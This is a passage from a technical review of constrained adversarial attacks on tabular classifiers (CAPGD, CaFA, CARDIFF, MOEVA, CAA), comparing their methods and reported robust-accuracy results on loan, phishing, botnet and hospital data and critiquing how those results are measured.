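The weaker version probably still repaired each row once at the end, as the released code does by default. Without that repair, it would be unlikely to cut RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 5.3%, since gradient steps alone would rarely satisfy the instalment equation. If it did repair rows at the end, late repair works far better for CAPGD than it did for the Carlini–Wagner attack. One likely reason is that CAPGD's penalties keep the row closer to valid throughout, so the final correction undoes less of the attack.

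The types of constraint explain the differences between data sets. The loan data has the instalment equation, which the operator can repair. The phishing data has rules such as the limit on hostname length and the if-then rule about slashes, which give the operator little or nothing to overwrite. The hospital rules are all linear, but the operator had no effect there, which suggests that few of them, if any, define a single feature. The botnet data contains equations, but they have sums on both sides.

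Repeated repair also makes the attack fail on a few rows. Over five runs on all the data sets, the version without repeated repair broke 93% of the rows that either version could break, and the full attack broke 99%. Only the version without repeated repair broke the remaining 1% or so, perhaps because a repair had pushed the row out of the budget or undone a useful step.

Dogoulis and colleagues measured large violations for CAPGD on the loan data. This is hard to reconcile with the repair operator's design, since a final repair should leave no error in the instalment equation. Either the violations came from rules that the operator cannot repair, or their version of CAPGD returned rows without a final repair.

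## CaFA and CARDIFF: restoring validity with a solver or a diffusion model

CAPGD's repair can only fix an equation that defines a single feature. CaFA and CARDIFF handle more kinds of rules by restoring validity in a separate step. CaFA first fools the network, then uses a solver to look for a valid row nearby. CARDIFF alternates between fooling the network and moving the row back towards validity with a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators.

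CaFA succeeded on up to 67% of rows in its main tests, although solver repair had failed completely in 2022. CARDIFF violated the loan data's constraints by much smaller amounts than other gradient attacks, but its published results do not include the share of valid loans.

### Learning the rules from the data

CPGD and CAPGD use handwritten constraint sets. CaFA takes only the feature types and ranges from the data set's designers and learns the relation constraints from the training rows.

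The relations it learns are denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two rows that cannot all be true together. In a table of addresses, for example, two rows cannot have the same postcode but different cities. The general form is

for all rows x and x′: not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₖ)

In CaFA's experiments, each p compares a feature of x with the same feature of x′, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. To check an altered row, CaFA substitutes it for x and a training row for x′. If the training row has the postcode 10115 and the city Berlin, the constraint becomes "the postcode is not 10115, or the city is Berlin".

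A program called FastADC finds the constraints. It allows exceptions in up to 1% of the training data, since otherwise a single faulty record could rule out a useful constraint. It finds too many to use, so the researchers ranked them, favouring short constraints with few exceptions. They kept the top 5,000 and paired each with one training row.

*CaFA* rates a constraint set on completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy every constraint. To measure soundness, the researchers altered genuine rows to break a rule they knew to be true, then counted how many of the altered rows the learned constraints rejected. For example, in a bank's marketing data, a client the bank has never contacted must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign.

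| Constraints learned from the bank data | Number | Completeness (%) | Soundness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1 | 7.1 |
| Denial constraints, set used in the attacks | 5,000 | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4 | 100 |
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1 | 7.9 |

An earlier attack used Valiant's algorithm. Each of the algorithm's rules requires a row to match at least one value from a list, which most rows do easily.

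The set of learned constraints used in the attacks rejects 11.7% of genuine bank clients and accepts about a quarter of the rows with a known error. "Valid" in CaFA's results therefore means that a row satisfies these constraints, and such a row may still be impossible in reality.

### TabPGD and its cost measure

CaFA's gradient attack, TabPGD, limits how far each numerical feature can move relative to its range:

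the largest |δᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ ε

Here Rᵢ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature i, and ε is 1/30 in the main tests. A count that runs from 0 to 300 can therefore change by at most 10. The limit does not apply to categories, but CaFA also measures the size of an attack by the number of features changed, and a new category counts as one change.

TabPGD works as follows:

1. Start from a random row within the budget that has legal types and categories.
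2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move each numerical feature by αRᵢ in the direction that raises the loss, and round those that must be whole numbers.
4. For each categorical feature, add the new gradient to the sum of the earlier ones and choose the category with the largest sum.
5. Clip the row to the legal ranges and the budget.
6. Stop if the network misclassifies the row. Otherwise go back to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

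When gradient steps are small, rounding a one-hot column restores the original category. Step 4 avoids this because TabPGD compares only the accumulated gradients, so the original category has no initial advantage.

As described, the attack still handles whole-number features poorly. The step length α is ε/100, or 1/3,000 of a feature's range, so a count with a range of 250 moves by about 0.08 per step and rounds back to its previous value. The random start can change such a count by up to 8, but later steps would not change it unless the released code handles rounding differently.

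An extension called CWL0 reduces the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD, then freezes the feature with the lowest score gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ at its original value. Here gᵢ is the gradient, and gᵢδᵢ estimates how much the change to that feature raised the loss. CWL0 then runs TabPGD again without the frozen feature, for up to 30 rounds.

### The solver step

If the altered row breaks a learned constraint, CaFA passes it to Z3, a solver for logical formulas. CaFA holds most features at the values from TabPGD and lets the solver change the rest. It frees the least constrained features first and uses a binary search to find the fewest free features that allow a solution, up to half of all features. The solution must also match the feature types and stay within the cost limit.

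Z3 has no information about the network, so its changes can undo the misclassification. CaFA reduces this risk by letting Z3 change as few features as possible. The risk remains considerable because TabPGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies a row, which may leave the row only just over the decision boundary.

### Results on phishing, bank and income data

The researchers tested CaFA on three small datasets. Phishing has 10,000 websites and 10 features. Bank Marketing has 45,000 clients and 11 features, and the task is to predict who will buy a service. Adult has 32,500 people and 13 features, and the task is to predict who earns above a certain income. The table gives success rates against a network with five hidden layers, averaged over three runs of 1,000 test rows each.

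| Attack | Phishing (%) | Bank (%) | Adult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| CPGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MOEVA | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| TabPGD | 19.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then solver | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

On the phishing data, the solver raised the share of valid rows from 19.4% to 88.5% but lowered the share that fooled the network from 99.8% to 78.5%. CWL0 slightly lowered the final success rate but reduced the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 3.1. It also helps without a solver, probably because changing fewer features breaks fewer relations. TabPGD with CWL0 alone succeeded on 47.4% of the phishing rows.

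CaFA also did better than MOEVA against TabNet on all three data sets, with success rates of 44.1% versus 37.3% on Phishing, 17.6% versus 12.6% on Bank, and 43.7% versus 30.7% on Adult.

All these figures may include easy successes. The paper's success rate covers every test row, including those the network already misclassifies, which make up 5% of the Phishing test set, 11% of Bank and 14% of Adult. None of the listed constraints makes a feature immutable either, so on Adult the attack could presumably change a person's age or sex.

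CPGD may have performed poorly because its constraint penalty was too light. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 0.1, a tenth of the original. CPGD then fooled the network on more than 99% of rows in every data set, but only 3.7% to 25.5% of its rows were valid, as one would expect if the penalty were too light.

### Why the solver works here

The main difference from the 2022 tests is probably the form of the constraints. Once a training row replaces x′, a denial constraint is a list of conditions on single features, at least one of which must hold. A solver can therefore satisfy a broken constraint by moving one feature past a threshold or to a particular value. The 2022 tests included equations, such as the instalment rule and the two packet totals, which restrict the features much more tightly. CaFA's learned constraints cannot express such equations because they contain no arithmetic.

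CaFA's success rate also depends on how strict the constraints are. On the bank data, it succeeded on about 78% of rows under a loose set of denial constraints, but on about 30% under the set that best balanced soundness and completeness. Under Valiant's constraints, which reject very little, it succeeded on 87.6% of the phishing rows.

CaFA's budget for numerical features is tighter than the one used for loans in 2022. If all seven numerical features in the bank data moved by the full 1/30, the L2 distance would be only 0.09, compared with a limit of 0.2 for the loans. But CaFA doesn't count changes to categorical features against ε. Under the L2 norm, switching a one-hot category adds a distance of √2, or 1.41, which is seven times the loan budget. About half the features in Phishing and Adult are categorical, so this is a large advantage.

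The two solver steps also differ in how much they can change. Simonetto and colleagues had the solver find a valid row close to PGD's output, with no stated limit on how many features it could change. On the botnet data, every row became valid, but none still fooled the network. CaFA keeps at least half of TabPGD's values fixed, which preserves more of the attack.

The success rate also depends on which attack produces the rows given to the solver. With the same solver and constraints, the success rate on phishing was 2.3% after PGD and 67.0% after TabPGD. Unlike the botnet rows, most of PGD's rows failed because they were invalid. After the solver step, 95.8% of them fooled the network but only 6.5% were valid. PGD used the same step size for every feature regardless of its scale, so it had probably broken too many constraints for the solver to fix by changing half the features.

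Running CaFA's solver step on the loan data would help distinguish between these explanations. The instalment equation has only one unknown when the amount, rate and term are fixed, so a solver that frees only the instalment can satisfy it immediately, which would amount to CAPGD's repair. However, CaFA frees the least constrained features first, so it might not free the instalment until late in the search.

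### From altered rows to working web pages

CaFA also tests whether an attacker could build something that matches its altered rows. The researchers took 11 recent phishing sites that their network detected, ran the attack on each site's features, and tried to edit the real page and address to match the result. At best, six of the 11 sites evaded the network after the edits.

One site needed three changes. Its address had to grow from 112 to 113 characters and lose one of its 15 digits, and the page had to include a function that sends form data by email. The researchers put that function in code that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before.

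The learned constraints did not help here, since CaFA produced as many buildable pages when it only kept the number of changed features low as it did with the solver. The constraints captured coarse rules, such as the number of digits in an address not exceeding its length, but missed finer ones between different percentages of links on a page. The test covered only 11 sites, so it could easily have missed a small benefit, but it shows that a row can satisfy the learned constraints and still be unusable to an attacker.

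### CaFA on kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* later used CaFA to test models other than neural networks. A kernel machine classifies a row by measuring its similarity to every training row and adding up the training rows' weighted votes. The study compared a neural network with kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel machine, and with recursive feature machines, kernel machines that also learn which features matter for similarity. The table gives accuracy in percent after the solver step.

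| Data set | Model | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Neural network | 94.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Phishing | Kernel ridge regression | 92.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Phishing | Recursive feature machine | 95.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Bank | Neural network | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Bank | Kernel ridge regression | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
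| Bank | Recursive feature machine | 89.7 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Adult | Neural network | 84.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Adult | Kernel ridge regression | 72.4 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Adult | Recursive feature machine | 80.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 |

The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on Phishing and Bank, and less robust on Adult. The table supports only part of this. On Phishing, the recursive feature machine is clearly more robust than the network, but kernel ridge regression is less robust than the network at the two smaller budgets. On Bank, kernel ridge regression is the most robust at every budget, while the recursive feature machine beats the network only at the largest.

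These percentages cover only the rows that satisfied the constraints, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 rows correctly before an attack, the attack returns 500 valid rows, and the model still classifies 300 of those correctly. The study's measure gives 60%, while TabularBench's would give 80% because it counts the 500 invalid rows as failed attacks.

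Each figure in the table may also come from a different selection of rows, which would explain some odd results. Before the solver step, the neural network scored 90.3% on the bank data at the smallest budget, higher than its clean accuracy of 87.8%. The recursive feature machine's accuracy on the same data is higher at ε = 0.075 than at 0.03, although a larger budget should only help an attacker.

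The bank data is a poor test of robustness. Only about 12% of the clients bought the service, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 88% of the time, and no attack could change its prediction. Kernel ridge regression, with a clean accuracy of 89.7%, may be robust on this data partly because it rarely predicts "yes".

The study used no gradient-free attack on the tabular data, although its image experiments show that PGD alone can overstate robustness. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, PGD with a budget of 8/255 left an approximate kernel machine built from random features with 84.6% accuracy, but an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs cut accuracy to 30.1%. That model differs from the two tested with CaFA, so similar gradient masking on the tabular data is possible but unproven.

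### How CARDIFF uses a diffusion model

Dogoulis and colleagues designed CARDIFF to correct approximate answers of many kinds, including predictions for electricity grids, and used constrained attacks as one of their tests. It needs a diffusion model trained on real data. In training, noise blurs each row x to varying degrees:

noisy row = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

The closer ᾱ is to zero, the less of the original row remains. A network learns to predict the noise, and this prediction is used to estimate the clean row. To refine a row, the model estimates the clean version, moves to a slightly less noisy row, and repeats. Standard diffusion models add fresh random noise at each step, but CARDIFF uses a deterministic version that does not, so the same input always gives the same result.

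These steps pull a row towards realistic data, but they do not enforce any particular rule. CARDIFF therefore corrects the row after each one. It measures the violation as

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + c₆(x)²

where each c is the error in one relation constraint. If x′ is the row after a diffusion step, the corrected row is x′ + γd, where d is the direction in which Φ falls fastest, scaled to length 1. The step length is

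γ = ( ⟨x̂ − x′, d⟩ + λΦ‖∇Φ‖ ) / ( 1 + λ‖∇Φ‖² )

Here x̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean row, the angle brackets mean the dot product, and λ sets the weight of the constraints. Dogoulis and colleagues report good results with λ close to zero.

With that choice, the correction can leave the rule broken. Suppose a single feature must equal 0.50, x′ is 0.30 and the model's estimate x̂ is 0.45. With λ = 0, γ is 0.15 and the correction moves the feature only to the estimate, 0.45. If the estimate is 0.25, γ is negative and the correction moves the feature away from 0.50. With a very large λ, γ is 0.10 and the feature moves to 0.40, which halves the error. Repeating such steps would bring the error close to zero without removing it.

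The full attack ends each cycle of PGD steps with several of these corrected diffusion steps, so the last steps move the example toward validity. But they can also undo the misclassification, and the description of the cycle includes no final projection onto the budget.

Dogoulis and colleagues also tested the refinement on a two-dimensional surface with three valleys. The diffusion steps usually found the deepest valley, while ordinary gradient descent often got stuck in a shallower one. But the diffusion steps also ended in the wrong valley when they started too far from the training data. PGD moves rows away from realistic data, so a long run of PGD steps could move a row too far for the diffusion model to correct. Short runs between refinements should reduce that risk.

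CARDIFF also needs constraints with usable gradients. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot enforce discontinuous or rule-based constraints without smoothing them or adding a separate projection. These include constraints on whole-number values, one-hot categories and the choice between a 36-month and a 60-month loan.

### What the loan results measure

The researchers compared four attacks on the Lending Club data and averaged the results over five runs.

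| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Mean violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the network more often than PGD or CPGD and had by far the smallest constraint violation. CAPGD fooled the network most often but had the largest violation.

The robust accuracies almost certainly count invalid rows as successful attacks. The paper does not state this, but its results suggest it. CPGD left 51.4% of the rows correctly classified, so clean accuracy must have been at least that high. PGD left 46.6%, so it must have made the network misclassify at least another 4.8% of rows. In the 2022 tests, PGD never produced a valid loan, and its mean violation here is large. If invalid rows had counted as failures, PGD should have had almost no effect. The usual formula for robust accuracy, as Dyrmishi and colleagues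 give it, also doesn't check validity.

The 39.8% is therefore not comparable with the TabularBench figures for CAPGD, which were computed with a validity check. A strict check would raise CARDIFF's robust accuracy, but by an unknown amount, since the paper doesn't report what share of rows are valid. That share can't be worked out from the mean violation. The mean would be 1.84 if 99 loans in 100 were valid and the last had a violation of 184, and also if every loan broke one rule by 1.36.

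Like CPGD's penalties, the violation score depends on units. If the instalment is in dollars, an error of $5 adds 25 to Φ, while an error of 0.1 in a ratio adds only 0.01, so one rule about large amounts could determine the ranking. Squaring also gives large errors disproportionate weight, which may hurt CAPGD because it takes much longer steps than CPGD. The score covers six relations, although other papers list nine or ten for this data set. CARDIFF also has an advantage because its corrections use the gradient of Φ, the same function used as the score.

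Maxime Cordy co-wrote the CPGD, CAPGD and CARDIFF papers, so the comparison is not independent. This overlap should have made it easier to run the older attacks correctly, which makes CAPGD's score of 157.8 even more puzzling.

A fairer comparison would count valid, misclassified loans for all four attacks, using the same budget and the full constraint set. CARDIFF could also finish by rounding the whole-number features and recomputing the instalment, as CAPGD's repair does. If its rows are as close to valid as the mean suggests, those changes would be small and the network might still misclassify many of the rows.

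## CAA: gradient steps first, evolutionary search second

Gradient attacks are fast, but CPGD and CAPGD never succeed on the botnet data (CTU-13). MOEVA, the evolutionary attack published alongside CPGD, is slower but finds valid rows there that fool some of the networks. Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row and then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed.

On every network tested, CAA is about as strong as the better of its two parts, and often stronger. It is also usually faster than MOEVA. With its default settings, it left one botnet network at 94.0% robust accuracy, but a longer search reduced that to zero.

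### How MOEVA searches

MOEVA uses the probabilities that a model predicts, but no gradients. For each row under attack it keeps a population of candidate rows, which all start as copies of the original. In preliminary experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that copies worked better than random rows, because the original already satisfies every constraint. Each generation then has four steps:

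1. Crossover: combine pairs of candidates into new rows. A child takes one block of columns from one parent and the remaining columns from the other.
2. Mutation: change some of the child's features at random, within their bounds and without touching immutable features.
3. Scoring: compute the probability of the critical class, the distance from the original and the total constraint penalty. Lower is better for all three.
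4. Selection: keep the best candidates for the next generation and discard the rest.

The selection step does not add the three scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of critical class | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
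| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B both go into the first group of survivors. MOEVA fills the population group by group and chooses among the last candidates to keep a variety of trade-offs. B fools the model but breaks a constraint, and a later mutation may fix the violation.

Crossover can break relations between features. If the loan amount and the instalment fall into different blocks, a child may get the amount from one parent and a mismatched instalment from the other, which worsens its penalty score. But the search can also leave the features in a difficult equation unchanged and alter others, while a gradient step moves nearly all mutable features at once.

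On the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues found that enforcing only the equation for packets sent was enough to stop CAPGD, but CAA still cut VIME's robust accuracy to 2.8% through MOEVA, its evolutionary search. With all 360 relation constraints enforced, CAA cut it only to 40.8%. The constraints seem to slow that search without stopping it.

In the main tests, MOEVA's search ran for 100 generations with 100 children each, which is about 10,000 predictions per row, while CAPGD computes about 20 gradients.

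### CAA's procedure

CAA takes a set of rows with their correct labels, the model, the constraint set Ω and the budget ε:

1. Set aside the rows that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the others.
3. Check each result. It must satisfy Ω, receive the wrong label and lie within the budget. Save the rows that pass all three tests.
4. Run MOEVA on the original versions of the rows that failed, and check its results in the same way.
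5. Where both attacks failed, return the original row.

MOEVA starts again from the original row and doesn't use CAPGD's failed attempt. The network may misclassify that attempt even though it breaks only one rule, so adding it to the starting population alongside the valid copies would be an easy variant to test.

The first version of CAA, from 2023, had three stages: CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues ordered them from least to most computation, so that the MOEVA search ran only on rows that the first two attacks could not break. They later dropped CPGD.

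### BF*, the attack that CAA leaves out

Simonetto and colleagues considered a second search attack, BF*, which is based on earlier work by Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (2018) treats an attack as a walk through a graph. Each point is a possible row, and each link is a change the attacker can make, with a cost. In the paper's toy example, a Twitter bot detector uses an account's age in days and its number of replies, so each account has up to four neighbours that differ from it by one day or one reply.

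A best-first search keeps a list of rows it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the row with the best score and stops if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise it adds that row's neighbours to the list and repeats. A* scores each row by adding the cost of reaching it to an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first misclassified row that A* takes from the list is guaranteed to have the lowest cost of any in the graph.

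Such estimates are easy to compute for linear models but much harder for neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) uses a greedy best-first search that needs only the model's scores. It measures costs in units such as dollars.

In the comparison with CAA, BF* divided each numerical feature into 150 bins and stopped after 100 steps, so its failure to find an adversarial example did not show that none existed. BF* also has no mechanism for handling relation constraints. Even so, it cut TabNet's robust accuracy on the botnet data from 96.1% to 13.0%, probably because it changes a few features of a valid row and leaves most relations untouched.

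### What each attack adds

Simonetto and colleagues counted the rows that each attack broke on their 20 networks, combining five runs with different random seeds. At least one of the three attacks broke 8,047 rows. MOEVA broke 953 that neither of the others did, CAPGD broke 477 and BF* broke 5. CAPGD broke 84% of the total, MOEVA broke 94%, and the two together broke all but 5 rows.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a selection of networks, and running times in seconds.

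| Data set | Network | Clean | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
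| CTU-13 | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65 | 49 |

Neither attack is stronger on every network. CAPGD leaves a lower robust accuracy than MOEVA on ten of the 20 networks, including all five trained on the hospital data (WiDS), and MOEVA leaves a lower one on eight. Testing VIME on the loan data with MOEVA alone would give a robust accuracy of 24.1%, about ten times the figure under CAA. On the botnet data, TabNet fails completely under CAA, but a test with CAPGD alone would not show this.

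According to the abstract of the CAA paper, CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of 20 settings, but according to the text, it is best in all but one. In the published results, CAA alone has the lowest robust accuracy on 14 networks, ties with MOEVA on the five botnet networks, and loses to BF* on the STG network for the loan data. "All but one" therefore counts ties as wins. The 17 probably includes three of the ties and excludes the two botnet networks that no attack affected.

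CAA keeps every success of CAPGD and runs MOEVA on the rest, so only random variation between runs could make it do worse than either one. BF* is the only attack in this comparison that isn't part of CAA, and on STG it reached 53.0% against CAA's 53.6%.

Running both attacks also makes the result depend less on how well each one works. CAPGD's figures changed by up to 34 points between the 2023 and 2024 papers for the six phishing and loan networks in both. CAA's figures changed by less than 6 points, because MOEVA succeeded on many of the rows where the earlier CAPGD had failed.

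### Where CAA saves time

CAA saves the most time over MOEVA on RLN with loan data, taking 10 seconds instead of 50. CAPGD successfully attacks nearly every row on that network, leaving few for MOEVA. Those remaining rows should take MOEVA less than a second, which suggests that starting it takes several seconds however few rows remain. Without that startup time, CAA would be far more than five times as fast as MOEVA.

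On the botnet data, CAPGD fails on every row, so running it first makes CAA take 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA. Across the other 15 networks combined, CAA takes 45% less time than MOEVA.

BF*'s running time varies widely. Against TabNet on the hospital data, it took 10,472 seconds, almost three hours, while CAA took 25 seconds. If each step tries every bin of all 186 features, it produces more than 27,000 neighbours, which would explain the delay. On the phishing data, BF* was faster than MOEVA against four of the five networks, but almost none of its attacks succeeded. Where BF* beat CAA, it took 191 seconds, compared with 57 for CAA. Simonetto and colleagues decided that five extra rows did not justify the additional time.

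### Longer runs

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the length of each stage while keeping the other fixed. Increasing CAPGD from 10 to 100 rounds helped little. It lowered CAA's robust accuracy by at most 3.7 points, for TabNet on the hospital data, and most of the gain came by round 20. CAPGD alone may have improved by more, since MOEVA would have broken some of the additional rows anyway.

The length of the evolutionary search matters much more on some networks than on others. The table gives CAA's robust accuracy in percent for different numbers of MOEVA generations.

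| Data set | Network | 50 | 100 (default) | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| URL | VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| URL | TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| CTU-13 | RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
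| CTU-13 | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

At the default setting, RLN looks like a very robust botnet detector, with 94.0% accuracy under attack, and far better than VIME. Doubling the length of the search cuts RLN's accuracy to 24.1%, and after 1,000 generations both networks have almost none left. RLN's high score therefore depended on the search stopping early. A developer who chose RLN over VIME based on the default figures would have gained nothing against an attacker who ran the search for longer.

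This could have been expected from the 2022 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, in which MOEVA succeeded on 12.92% of the botnet rows after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. They therefore used 1,000 generations on that data set and 100 on the others. They write that their 2024 tests followed the settings recommended in the original papers, but they ran 100 generations on every data set. If running time grows in proportion to the number of generations, 1,000 generations against RLN would take about 15 minutes.

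On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rises from 7.9% to 10.5% as the search gets longer. This happens because MOEVA returns its last population and can lose successful rows found earlier. Its selection step may discard a valid row that fools the network in favor of rows that are closer to the original or have a lower probability of the critical class. With a population ten times larger, the success rate kept rising with the number of generations, but the search took 3.4 times as long. A simpler remedy would be to save every candidate that passes CAA's three checks as soon as it appears. MOEVA already computes the scores needed, so this would add almost no computation, and a longer run could never do worse than its own earlier generations.

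### What a surviving row proves

When CAA succeeds on a row, anyone can verify the success by checking that the altered row satisfies Ω, lies within the budget and gets the wrong label. A failure shows only that these two searches, with these settings, found no such row.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Adding an attack to an ensemble can lower this bound or leave it unchanged, but no number of attacks makes it a guarantee of robustness.

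The same reasoning applies to repeated runs. Simonetto and colleagues report the average robust accuracy over five seeds, but a row is vulnerable if the attack succeeds on it in any one run. Counting every such row as broken would give a tighter bound without any more runs. The difference could be considerable for VIME on the botnet data, where the 95% confidence interval is ±4.7 points.

Croce and Hein built a similar ensemble, AutoAttack, for image classifiers. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 cases, by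 more than 10 points in 13 of them. One network had 89.48% robust accuracy against the first version of Auto-PGD and 0% against the second.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Simonetto and colleagues recommend CAA for the same role on tabular data. But CAA has been tested much less stringently, because its main results come from networks its developers trained themselves, while AutoAttack overturned figures that other groups had published.

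Some image classifiers also have a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, which these tabular tests lack. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, AutoAttack left 93.96% robust accuracy and mathematical verification proved at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between the two. For STG on the botnet data, CAA gives an upper bound of 95.3%, but the lower bound is still zero.

A verification method that ignores the constraints Ω could raise the lower bound on robust accuracy, because if no row within the budget fools the network, no valid row does either. Kulynych and colleagues use this relation to derive cost estimates for a restricted set of rows from a larger continuous space. The bound on robust accuracy would often be useless. VIME, for instance, is easy to fool once most of the botnet constraints are removed. But STG withstood CAA under every selection of constraints that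 Simonetto and colleagues tried, so it would be a good candidate for such a proof.

### Attacks that could tighten the bound

CAA combines one gradient attack with one evolutionary search. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues lists many more attacks, including 23 that use no gradients. Many of these do not handle relation constraints. BF* does not either, but it still found five new rows because CAA's final check can reject anything invalid.

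One obvious addition to CAA is to test rows that were altered to fool other models. Simonetto and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and provide no gradients, so CAA could use only MOEVA. On the loan data, this direct attack left the forest with 22.3% robust accuracy, while loans altered to fool one of the neural networks left it with only 5.3%. A tester could likewise attack several other networks and try the altered rows on the target network. Trying each row takes one prediction.

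The solver in *CaFA* could handle rows where CAPGD causes a misclassification but breaks a constraint, and FENCE's family updates could handle the packet equations. Both work differently from CAPGD and MOEVA, which use the same penalty functions and may both fail when those functions steer the search in the wrong direction.

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted class. One of them, HopSkipJump, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Silva and colleagues found that their version for tabular data, which keeps categorical values valid, took only slightly longer than the unconstrained one. It produced about four times as many adversarial rows as a constrained version of Boundary Attack, another decision-based method, but its rows were further from the originals. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents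 another decision-based attack, designed for tables that mix numbers and categories.

An attack of this kind would be especially informative for STG and TabTransformer on the botnet data, because it does not rely on changes in their predicted probabilities. It could start from a real row of harmless traffic, replace its immutable features with those of the botnet row, and check whether the network still classifies the result as harmless. If the network never does, even without a distance limit, the immutable features probably determine its decision.

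## How far a row may move: budgets and distance norms

A robust accuracy figure holds only for a particular perturbation budget ε. Most of the results so far use an L2 distance of 0.5. All pixels in an image share one unit, so a single number can limit them all. In a table, one column may hold euros, another a count of accounts and a third a code for a loan's purpose, so a distance of 0.5 means nothing until the columns share a common scale. The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of ε.

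### From euros to a common scale

There are two usual methods. Min-max scaling maps the lowest value in a column to 0 and the highest to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

min-max: (x − min) / (max − min)

standardised: (x − mean) / standard deviation

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, lists robustness to very small standard deviations as one reason to prefer min-max scaling. If a column hardly varies, standardisation turns a trivial change into a large distance. But min-max scaling depends entirely on the column's two most extreme values.

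Nine loan applicants have incomes from €20,000 to €60,000, in steps of €5,000. A tenth, who earns €1,020,000, then joins them. The table shows how far an attack with ε = 0.5 could move an applicant's income if it changed nothing else. The last row assumes 999 ordinary applicants with the same spread as the first nine.

| Applicants | Min-max scaling | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ordinary | €20,000 | €6,500 |
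| 9 ordinary, 1 very rich | €500,000 | €147,000 |
| 999 ordinary, 1 very rich | €500,000 | €16,800 |

Under min-max scaling, one rich applicant in a thousand multiplies the permitted change by 25. Under standardisation, the effect shrinks as the table grows, but the outlier still more than doubles the permitted change. Taking logarithms before min-max scaling would limit the ratio of the new income to the old one, and with these incomes ε = 0.5 would let the attack multiply an income by about seven.

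A developer who removes outliers before scaling makes the attack harder without making the network more robust. Distances from different papers are comparable only if the papers scale their columns the same way.

### The same edit under four norms

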